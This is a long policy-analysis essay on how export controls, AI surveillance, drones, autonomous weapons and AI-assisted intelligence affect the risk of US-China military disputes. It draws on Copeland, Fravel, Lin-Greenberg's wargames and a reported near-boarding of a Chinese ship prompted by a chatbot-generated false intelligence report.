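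The Affiliates Rule would have extended American export controls to foreign subsidiaries half-owned by companies already on the US blacklist. Washington reportedly agreed to delay the rule in return for China pausing its rare-earth export controls (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025).

Nvidia may sell its powerful H200 AI chip to China, but its better chips remain off limits. Under the conditions listed in The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, an outside laboratory must test the chips, Chinese buyers may not use them for military purposes, and China may receive at most half as many as American customers buy. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

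Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers then rose, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping the chips, and gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

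Other chips arrive illegally. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes one suspected route through Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some of Nvidia's checks on its shipments. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Two bipartisan bills would tighten the controls.

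Lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with its limits on data centres abroad, according to a UBS note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

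China's strongest countermeasure is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines 91 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to the same article. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the pause on the October 2025 controls now runs to 10 January 2027, the day the wider trade truce is due to expire. China still bans exports of the minerals covered by the pause to American military users.

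### Expected trade and the risk of war

Economists and political scientists have long argued that trade discourages war because fighting would interrupt it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about the trade they have now.

Suppose a government gains 10 points a year from trade with a rival, war would end that trade, and the government expects to gain 40 points by fighting. If it expects trade to continue at this level for ten years, peace is worth 100 points and it has no reason to fight. If it expects trade to fall to 2 points a year after the first year, peace is worth only 28 points, and war looks better. Another government might gain just 3 points from trade this year but expect 10 in each of the next nine. Peace would be worth 93 points to it, so it would be less likely to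 fight than the government that expects a decline, even though it trades less today.

In Copeland's account, a government that relies on a rival for something vital may reduce that reliance if it thinks it could be cut off, and doing so alarms the rival. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. It describes the past four years fairly well, since American controls have pushed China to make its own chips, and Chinese controls have pushed the United States to look for other sources of rare earths.

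Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991, and found support for it in 86.7 per cent of the cases he counted. Benjamin Fordham objects that the book examines only crises, wars and the years leading up to them (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). It leaves out long periods of good relations, such as those between Britain and the United States after 1896, so it cannot show how often leaders expect to lose trade and no crisis follows. Monteiro and Debs add that the theory does not explain where leaders' expectations come from.

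Beijing's expectations are particularly hard to infer in this case. It may be refusing chips it could buy because it expects Washington to cut off the supply later. It may also be preparing for a confrontation in which it would rather not depend on American suppliers. Both explanations are consistent with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

### The comparison with 1941

In July 1941 Japan occupied southern French Indochina. The United States, followed by Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies, froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports. Japanese military leaders thought their oil reserves would last two years at most. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved south towards the Dutch oil wells. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* models this choice, with dependence on strategic imports able to lead a rising country to strike first if its rivals could blockade it.

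Chips differ from oil in three ways that weaken the comparison with Japan. A navy burns its oil, while a data centre can use the same chips for years, so a chip embargo does not give China a deadline to act. China can also make its own AI chips, though they are worse, whereas Japan could not produce enough oil at home. Japan could hope to capture oil wells and use them, but taking Taiwan would probably stop the flow of advanced chips altogether.

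The policies also differ. The United States is still offering to sell some chips, and China can bargain with its rare earths. The two governments have negotiated pauses in some of their restrictions. A war would be far more dangerous for China than it seemed to Japan's leaders in 1941, because the United States has nuclear weapons.

Fordham thinks domestic politics helped cause Japan's decision. Years of pressure, including assassinations, had left the country with leaders who would go to war to keep its status as a great power, though many of them expected to lose. Different leaders might have accepted the American terms. The embargo may therefore have been necessary for the attack but not enough to cause it on its own.

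The comparison with Japan in 1941 becomes stronger if US restrictions spread from chips to oil. China imports much of its oil by sea, and the United States might try to block those shipments in a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese leaders who expected a blockade could face a deadline like Japan's, to act before their oil ran short. The chip controls would then matter mainly as a sign of what Washington was prepared to do.

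Since October 2022 China has answered the chip controls with economic measures, and none of the likely disputes listed earlier began over the controls. Four years is a short time, but China had plenty of opportunity to respond militarily and apparently did not.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and domestic control comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, public demands and political threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other public security bodies.

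When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Richer or faster-changing places might have both more unrest and more AI purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no obvious effect on police budgets. When they looked only at the differences in unrest that weather could predict, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

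To find out whether police AI reduced unrest, researchers compared how prefectures responded to weather that made protest more likely. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect.

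The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to nearly a half in the simplest version of the calculation. Although the weather is random, the police chose where to buy AI, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data end before the spread of large language models and cover only local protest, which is weak evidence about rivalries among senior leaders.

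### Whether secure leaders pick fewer fights

According to diversionary-war theory, leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to win support. A common example is Argentina's military government, which was deeply unpopular when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. If Chinese leaders behaved this way, surveillance that reduced unrest would also reduce the number of disputes.

In a 2005 article, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Taylor Fravel found, by contrast, that China had offered to compromise in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949.

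| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 |

China made many of these offers when its leaders felt insecure, for example after the revolt in Tibet and during separatist violence in Xinjiang. They needed neighbours to close their borders to rebels or recognise Chinese rule, and were willing to give up land in return. In the settlements, China received 18 per cent of the territory it disputed with Burma and 6 per cent of the territory it disputed with Nepal. Fravel calls the result a "diversionary peace". He also cites cross-country research that found insecure leaders were less likely than secure ones to start an international crisis.

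If Fravel is right, better surveillance could make China less willing to compromise, because its leaders would need less help from their neighbours. But China did not always show restraint when it was insecure at home. It fought India in 1962, soon after the Tibetan revolt and a famine. Fravel regards the 1958 shelling of Taiwanese-held islands as perhaps the one clear case in which radical politics at home made China belligerent.

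The United States has no land border with China and can't help it police one. China has never offered to compromise over Taiwan, whatever the state of its domestic politics. Both theories therefore apply less to disputes with the United States than to disputes with a neighbour such as Tajikistan. Fravel's later paper, *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2007), is more relevant because it finds that declines in bargaining power explain most of China's uses of force over territory.

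Surveillance might matter more once a dispute has started. Leaders who can use it to contain angry crowds can back down with less fear for their own position, which should make escalation less likely. But they may also worry less about public anger over a long and bloody war. That would leave fewer settlements they preferred to war, as in the earlier example of a ruler who loses nothing personally by fighting.

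### Number, severity and location

Taiwan's chip industry probably has little effect on the number of disputes, since China can fly patrols and hold exercises without stopping production. It has more effect on their severity. It makes a blockade or invasion less attractive to China, but gives the United States a stronger reason to join the fighting and stay in it if either happens. It may also change where minor disputes occur, if China prefers to apply pressure around outlying islands or in the South China Sea, where the factories are not at risk.

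Export controls have so far produced a trade conflict, with no visible change in the number or severity of military disputes. A sudden, much wider embargo during a crisis could make that crisis more severe. Domestic surveillance is unlikely to change how often China confronts the United States, and it could make disputes either more or less severe. Its clearest likely effect is on where disputes occur, because a government that needs less help from its neighbours may be harder to deal with along its land borders.

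## Uncrewed systems and the cost of a show of force

Uncrewed systems, meaning aircraft, ships and submarines with nobody aboard, affect how much a government risks in acts far short of war, such as flying past a rival's coast to make a point. If those acts become less risky, governments will probably do them more often. Whether that makes war more likely depends largely on what happens after one side shoots.

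### Fewer lives at risk, more flights

A government that sends a crewed plane to photograph a rival's base near a disputed border risks losing the pilot, or seeing the pilot paraded on television. If it sends a drone, it risks only the machine, so it can fly missions it would otherwise have ruled out. More missions lead to more encounters with the rival's forces. The rival also has less reason to hold its fire, because shooting down a drone kills nobody. According to ExecutiveGov, Foeke Postma and Wim Zwijnenburg of the Dutch organisation PAX concluded in 2018 that drones lower the threshold for using force on both sides.

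Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, accepts these steps and adds another in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019). A government that loses a drone has no crew to rescue or avenge, so it has less need to retaliate. It can even pretend nothing happened.

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. The two cases make an unusually good comparison because they involved the same governments. But the jet was also worth more than the drone, and a second loss in two months might have angered Moscow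 even if it had been another drone.

The United States behaved in a similar way during the Cold War. China and the Soviet Union shot down dozens of American military aircraft, including some drones, outside combat zones. Lin-Greenberg found that the United States generally refused to acknowledge the lost drones, even after its rivals had displayed the wreckage. But when North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States began a large military mobilisation.

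Some governments do escalate over drones. In *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, Woodhams and Borrie describe how Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace in February 2018, then bombed the Iranian forces in Syria that it thought had launched it. During the raid Israel lost an F-16 fighter, apparently to a Syrian missile. Lin-Greenberg's argument about restraint concerns the state that loses the drone, but in this case Israel escalated after a drone entered its airspace.

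### Three decisions in a wargame

Lin-Greenberg tested his theory in November 2017 with 28 American players who had military experience. He divided them into seven teams, which acted as planners at a US air operations centre. They had to protect Dakastan, an invented American ally, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. He used fictional countries so that players could speak freely without giving away secrets.

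In one scenario, each team had to send a reconnaissance flight along the border, using an MQ-1 Predator drone, a crewed MC-12 Liberty or both. The two aircraft were about equally good at gathering intelligence. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. All seven considered the risk to American crews. Because every team had to send an aircraft, the game showed which one they preferred but not whether drones lead to more missions.

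Lin-Greenberg's survey of the American public is better evidence on that point. He asked people about a strike on a chemical weapons laboratory.

| Means of attack | Approve if success is likely | Approve if success is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 77% | 40% |
| Crewed aircraft | 61% | 20% |
| Ground forces | 53% | 16% |

Using drones raised support for a mission, but the chance of success mattered more. People preferred a crewed mission that would probably succeed to a drone mission that would probably fail.

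In another scenario, an armed Katunian aircraft had crossed the border, was ignoring radio calls and would reach an airbase used by American forces in 30 minutes. Three teams learned it was a crewed Su-25 jet. They looked for innocent explanations, such as a defecting pilot or a broken radio, and planned to escort the jet away before doing anything that might kill the pilot. The other four faced a CH-4, a Chinese-made attack drone. They were quicker to assume hostile intent and more willing to destroy the aircraft without taking every intermediate step. One team skipped warning shots because there was no pilot aboard to see them.

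NATO countries made a similar distinction between drones and crewed aircraft in 2025. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, they typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to bring them down.

In the third wargame scenario in Lin-Greenberg (2022), *Wargame of Drones*, a Katunian missile hit an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan. Four teams were told the plane was a Predator drone, and three were told it was an MC-12 with a crew of four. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes.

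The players also talked differently. Those who had lost a drone joked about billing Katunia for it, while a colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Losing a drone kept the dispute at a lower level but did not end it. The drone teams worried about looking weak, and their proposals included diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a higher alert and a show of force. Several of these would be threats or displays on the hostility scale.

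Seven games is a very small sample. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be the three whose crews had died is one in 35. That is fairly strong evidence that the crew made a difference, but it is a poor guide to how large the difference would be in a real crisis. The players had half an hour, faced no opposing team and were dealing with a country that could do the United States far less harm than China could.

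To check the result, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued. In an earlier sample of 78 officers, 37 per cent wanted a military response when a drone was lost, compared with 81 per cent when a pilot had died.

### What other surveys and data add

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports a similar pattern in a survey experiment that Paul Scharre and two other researchers ran with 259 Americans recruited online in 2016. Of these, 72 per cent supported shooting down another country's aircraft over disputed territory if it was a drone, and 45 per cent if it had a crew. After losing one of their own aircraft, 23 per cent would shoot down the next enemy plane if the loss was a drone, compared with 64 per cent if it was crewed.

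The Americans were also more willing to send a drone into danger than a crewed plane, as were 263 people surveyed in India and 656 people with more knowledge of defence. But in the Indian group, the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to whether people would shoot or escalate. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to border clashes because of Kashmir. People who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate over a lost drone. These exceptions matter when applying the results to China, because none of the experiments included Chinese officers or members of the Chinese public.

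Data on real conflicts are less informative. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024) looked for a link between small states' combat drones and international crises from 2000 to 2020 and found no significant one. It estimated that drones raised the chance of a crisis between two countries in a given year by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The baseline chance was about 4 per cent, so drones could have doubled the number of crises without the study detecting it. Hung also counted a state as owning drones only from the year it first used them in a conflict, so the measure of ownership partly reflects whether a state had fought.

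Research on civil wars gives more reason for worry. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025) that drones have made these wars easier to start, longer and deadlier. Their argument may apply less to disputes between China and the United States, because most of those begin with patrols, while the parties to a civil war are already trying to defeat each other.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, which is roughly the situation over Taiwan. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic damage it suffers or increasing the political benefits of fighting. Each effect is small and uncertain.

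Lower losses narrow the bargaining range. If uncrewed forces cut each side's losses in the earlier example from 10 points to 5, the range would shrink from 20 points to 10, and a small misjudgement could leave the two sides with no deal they both preferred to fighting.

The dissertation advises the United States to concentrate on technology that improves its chance of winning and makes forces cheaper to mobilise. American promises to defend a third country would then be more believable to an aggressor. The dissertation also reports that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a hypothetical scenario, while moral arguments had the most influence. This finding challenges the standard argument, which usually assumes that fear of casualties makes voters, and therefore leaders, more cautious. That assumption may fit American politics better than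 Russian or Chinese politics.

### What a drone patrol proves

Drones may also be worse than crewed patrols at showing a government's resolve. Almost any government would risk a cheap drone, so sending one proves little. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which draws on a wargame with autonomous systems, suggests that crewed forces may deter better for this reason, although replacing them with machines would not necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

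Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a threat can be credible without being costly. Her argument, based partly on a survey of foreign military officers, appears in I-Connect007's *Armed Drones Changing Conflict Faster Than Anticipated*. A state's threat to attack may be easier to believe if it can keep up the attack for months without losing anyone. This argument applies better to armed drones that threaten punishment than to unarmed ones on patrol. If drone patrols fail to impress a rival, a government may have to send crewed ships as well, which will increase the total number of encounters.

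### The glider and the balloon

On 15 December 2016 an American survey ship, the USNS Bowditch, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy salvage ship came within 500 yards, launched a small boat and took one of the gliders, according to Stars and Stripes' *China returns underwater drone seized in South China Sea*. The glider had been measuring the temperature, salinity and clarity of the water. Such measurements help a navy use sonar, and the PLA later asked Chinese companies for AI to predict some of them.

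The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) described the glider as a "sovereign immune vessel", a legal status that protects a state's ships from seizure by other states. Fortune's *China to return seized US drone* (2016) reported that China's defence ministry accused Washington of "hyping up" the incident but promised to return the glider. A Chinese ship handed it to an American destroyer on 19 December, near where China had seized it.

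The contrast with the EP-3 collision of 2001 fits Lin-Greenberg's theory. China held the American crew for more than a week while the two governments argued over the wording of an apology. The 2016 dispute, in which there was no crew to hold, ended in four days. But China seized the glider in front of the Bowditch and left the ship alone, which suggests that it was more willing to seize the glider because it had no crew.

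In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace over Alaska, crossed part of Canada and spent several days above the continental United States. Washington said it was spying, while Beijing called it a civilian weather airship blown off course. An F-22 fighter shot it down on 4 February, once it was off South Carolina and the debris would fall into the sea. China protested, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, but Chinese forces did not retaliate.

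China would hardly have sent a crewed aircraft over Montana, and an American president would have hesitated much longer before firing at one. The balloon still did a good deal of diplomatic damage. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing and did not go until June. People across the United States could see the balloon, so neither government could quietly ignore it.

### Chinese drones near Japan and Taiwan

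In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims. After reports that Japan might allow its forces to shoot down such drones, China's defence ministry warned that it would regard a shootdown as an act of war. Japan nevertheless eased its rules on firing at uncrewed craft in February 2023, soon after the balloon incident. Chinese drones have often flown between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, and Japan has sent crewed fighters to watch them.

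Taiwanese soldiers shot down a small civilian drone near the island of Kinmen in September 2022, after weeks of similar flights from the Chinese coast. In April 2023 a Chinese military drone flew around Taiwan. On 17 January 2026 another crossed Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, flying too high for the garrison's weapons to reach. Taiwan broadcast warnings, and the drone left after about eight minutes.

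Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell in early 2026, but it is unclear from the totals whether China is using drones to replace crewed flights or to add to them. The risk depends heavily on which it is doing. The flights near Japan and Taiwan are not themselves disputes with the United States, but the United States has said its treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus, so shooting down an aircraft there could quickly involve American forces.

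### Many small clashes or a few dangerous ones

The expected number of escalations is the number of encounters, multiplied by the share that turn into clashes, multiplied by the share of clashes that escalate. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Encounters | Clash rate | Clashes | Clashes that escalate | Expected escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 100 | 2% | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
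| Uncrewed | 400 | 4% | 16 | 5% | 0.8 |
| Fewer uncrewed | 300 | 4% | 12 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Crewed and uncrewed | 500 | 3.6% | 18 | 7.8% | 1.4 |
| Uncrewed, escalating more often | 400 | 4% | 16 | 10% | 1.6 |

Replacing 100 crewed encounters with 400 uncrewed ones produces eight times as many clashes but only a third more escalations. Replacing them with 300 uncrewed encounters leaves the expected number of escalations unchanged. If China and the United States keep all their crewed patrols and add 400 uncrewed encounters, the expected number of escalations more than doubles.

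The wargames and surveys best support a lower escalation rate. They also suggest a higher clash rate, because players and respondents were more willing to shoot at drones. Nobody has a good estimate of how many extra encounters drones cause, and that number matters just as much. Lin-Greenberg, who extends his argument in *The Remote Revolution* (2025), calls the temptation to use drones more freely a "moral hazard".

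The sum also treats every escalation as equally bad. Escalation after a drone loss may mean shooting down the other side's next drone, while after a pilot's death it may mean bombing a missile battery. The Correlates of War data would miss much of this difference, because shooting down a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft scores 4 on the hostility scale, and all 16 clashes might count as a single dispute. Lin-Greenberg argues that measures of escalation should distinguish between crewed and uncrewed systems.

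### When no one is at the controls

Most of this evidence concerns drones that a person flies remotely. An autonomous craft chooses at least some of its own actions after launch. Militaries want this partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote pilot. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because they could finish their missions when communication is impossible. The PLA has the same problem, since American forces would try to jam its drones too. But without a link, a commander who sees an incident developing cannot call the craft back.

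Autonomy also allows one person to send out a swarm. Losing one drone out of 200 might matter little to the owner, but a ship's captain can't ignore 200 drones heading towards the ship. The wargame teams had half an hour to decide how to respond to one intruder. A captain facing a swarm might have a minute, and no way to check which drones were armed. Woodhams and Borrie point out that people who cannot tell whether a drone is armed may assume the worst.

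Intent is also harder to judge when a craft is uncrewed. If a fighter pilot flies dangerously close, the other side can reasonably blame the pilot or the pilot's commander. An uncrewed boat that swerves towards a destroyer may be following orders, avoiding a fishing net or malfunctioning. In December 2017 an Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after its operators lost control of it. China accused India of invading its airspace, though diplomats settled the matter. An autonomous craft's software may also work as designed and still do something no one wanted.

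An incident can be easier to end when it is unclear who was responsible. A government can blame a software fault and withdraw, and its rival can accept the excuse without looking weak. But a government that ordered the manoeuvre behind the incident can use the same excuse. If it blames the software every time, its rival will eventually stop believing it and may respond forcefully to a real malfunction.

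The most discussed danger is that two automated systems could react to each other. Suppose an American uncrewed ship switches on its targeting radar when another craft comes within 300 metres, and a Chinese one fires when it detects a targeting radar. Each rule might seem sensible on its own, but together they could turn a near miss into an exchange of fire before either side's supervisor had understood the first alarm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that such reactions could cause "flash wars".

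Putting a person in charge of each decision would slow the exchange, but commanders may be reluctant to accept the delay. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses the argument that faster combat will leave people too little time to respond, making a human supervisor a liability. It gives the example of Phalanx, a last-ditch defensive weapon on US Navy ships.

In RAND's 2020 wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom their machines had to signal resolve, which suggests that governments might loosen control just when a crisis became serious. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. CLAWS (2026), a study from an Indian military think tank, also concluded that autonomous weapons push states towards escalation,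 based on a scenario exercise and two game-theory models. Exercises and models like these can show how such escalation might happen, but not how often it would.

A captain has to protect the people aboard and may feel obliged to fire first. An uncrewed ship can take the first hit without endangering a crew, so as a precaution its owner could forbid it to fire in self-defence during peacetime. Owners will accept this restriction more readily for a cheap boat than for a large submarine. Breaking Defense reports a CNAS scholar's view that existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air are poorly suited to uncrewed craft.

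### How far the findings carry over

Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that greater autonomy raises unanswered questions. People will probably still care less about losing a machine than a crew, even if the machine is autonomous. But the Predator was old, fairly cheap and familiar. Three of the four teams that lost one thought Katunia could gain sensitive technology from the wreckage, but players generally did not consider it sensitive enough to risk escalation by recovering or destroying the wreckage. One officer said the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify sending special forces or bombing the remains. An uncrewed submarine carrying secret sonar equipment might be that sensitive, and a rival could capture it intact at sea. Lin-Greenberg also expects states to lose patience after repeated losses, sooner if they have few drones.

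Restraint is much less likely if the uncrewed craft kills someone. A boat that rams a crewed ship, or a drone that collides with a patrol plane, could cause as much anger as a missile strike. The players also knew who had shot down their aircraft and could assume it was deliberate, but after a collision between two autonomous craft, each government might believe the other had attacked.

It is also uncertain whether Chinese leaders would respond to the loss of a drone as American officers did. China threatened war in 2013 if Japan shot down one of its drones, but did not respond with force when the United States shot down its balloon in 2023. The 2013 threat was meant to deter Japan from shooting, so China's response to the loss of the balloon is probably the better guide, at least for a craft that Beijing has already described as civilian and off course.

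## AI in intelligence and crisis decisions

Intelligence officers increasingly use AI to work out what a rival is doing, so AI can affect whether a government sends its forces out, as well as what happens when they meet the other side. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the clearest known example involving China in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. They reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot.

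### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The United States was at war with Iran at the time. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's special forces, had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo list. According to Ynetnews, which retold CNN's report, the analyst put this intelligence into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

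The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The new format added no evidence, but it probably made the mistake more dangerous. Commanders tend to rely on such reports, partly because an analyst has normally gone through the sources to write one. An officer who had seen only the chatbot's answer might have asked where it came from.

According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to start, after they looked more closely at the false report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

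It is unclear why the officers looked again. They may always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late. But if one of them just happened to have doubts, the next false report may go undetected. American officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it, which makes luck a more plausible explanation.

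CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *‘It almost started a war’* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. The account rests entirely on anonymous sources. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Pentagon official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

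The historical record suggests that one of CNN's sources went too far in saying the report "almost started a war". In 1993 American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China demanded an apology and did not get one, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding would have been more provocative than that inspection, which China had agreed to, and might have hurt members of the crew. Even so, war would have required several further decisions by both governments.

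The preparations would not count as a militarised dispute under the Correlates of War rules, because they were secret. The rules also exclude accidents, but that exclusion would not have applied to a boarding, because the troops would have acted deliberately and on orders, even though their reason for acting was false. If the ship belonged to the Chinese government, the boarding would probably have been a use of force, at level 4. If it belonged to a private company, the classification would depend on how Beijing responded, as with any seized merchant ship.

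Beijing would also have had trouble correcting the mistake in time. A government that really was shipping nuclear parts would have denied it too, so a truthful denial would not have been very convincing.

### Fear of falling behind

The error was entirely American. China's progress in AI contributed only indirectly, because fear of falling behind China is one reason the Pentagon is adopting AI so quickly.

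In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" to give AI to about 3 million military and civilian staff. On 23 September, five days after CNN's report, Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon official responsible for AI, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament" in the race with Beijing. He said up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Before the platform opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI.

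The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* makes a common argument for this hurry. Because militaries adopt AI slowly, as Scharre described, the advantage should go to the country that puts its models to use faster, even if its rival's models are a few months ahead.

Chinese military writers draw the same lesson from watching the United States. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a reason for the PLA to adopt AI faster. Yet China's defence ministry had warned Washington against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

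It is hard to say how much of the American hurry to adopt AI is due to China. The Pentagon would want quicker targeting and less paperwork even without a rival, and millions of civilians have started using chatbots at work for reasons unrelated to strategy. Competition may affect safeguards more than adoption, because officials who think they are in a race have a reason to put off checks that would slow analysts down. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust the tools.

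### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it with a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid prompted a wrong action, students took it about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments contradicted the aid.

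*Algorithms and Influence* (2022), by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, examines how AI affects decisions in an international crisis. In 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to accept its advice too readily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a great deal.

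If soldiers and analysts behave like the study's participants, the risk of automation bias may be greatest while an armed force is adopting AI. Most of the Pentagon's 2 million weekly users can't have had long to learn where the tools fail, and the PLA will presumably go through the same stage. But the participants were members of the public, and a wrong answer did them no harm. Professionals who are accountable for their mistakes may check more carefully, though the analyst in the ship case apparently did not.

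### Why the PLA wants help for its officers

The PLA has its own slogan, the "five incapables", for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. Few officers have had any chance to learn these skills in combat. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul infer from the procurement requests described earlier that Chinese leaders may look to AI decision support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

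Some PLA writers expect commanders to ask a language model about similar past wars before they plan an operation. Others want AI to stand in for a commander in simulations. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes a program that Chinese researchers built because their simulations of joint operations lacked a top commander. The program can imitate the styles of well-known generals, including Peng Dehuai, who led Chinese forces aggressively in the Korean War. This makes it useful for running many experiments, but imitating a past general is very different from advising a current one in a crisis over Taiwan.

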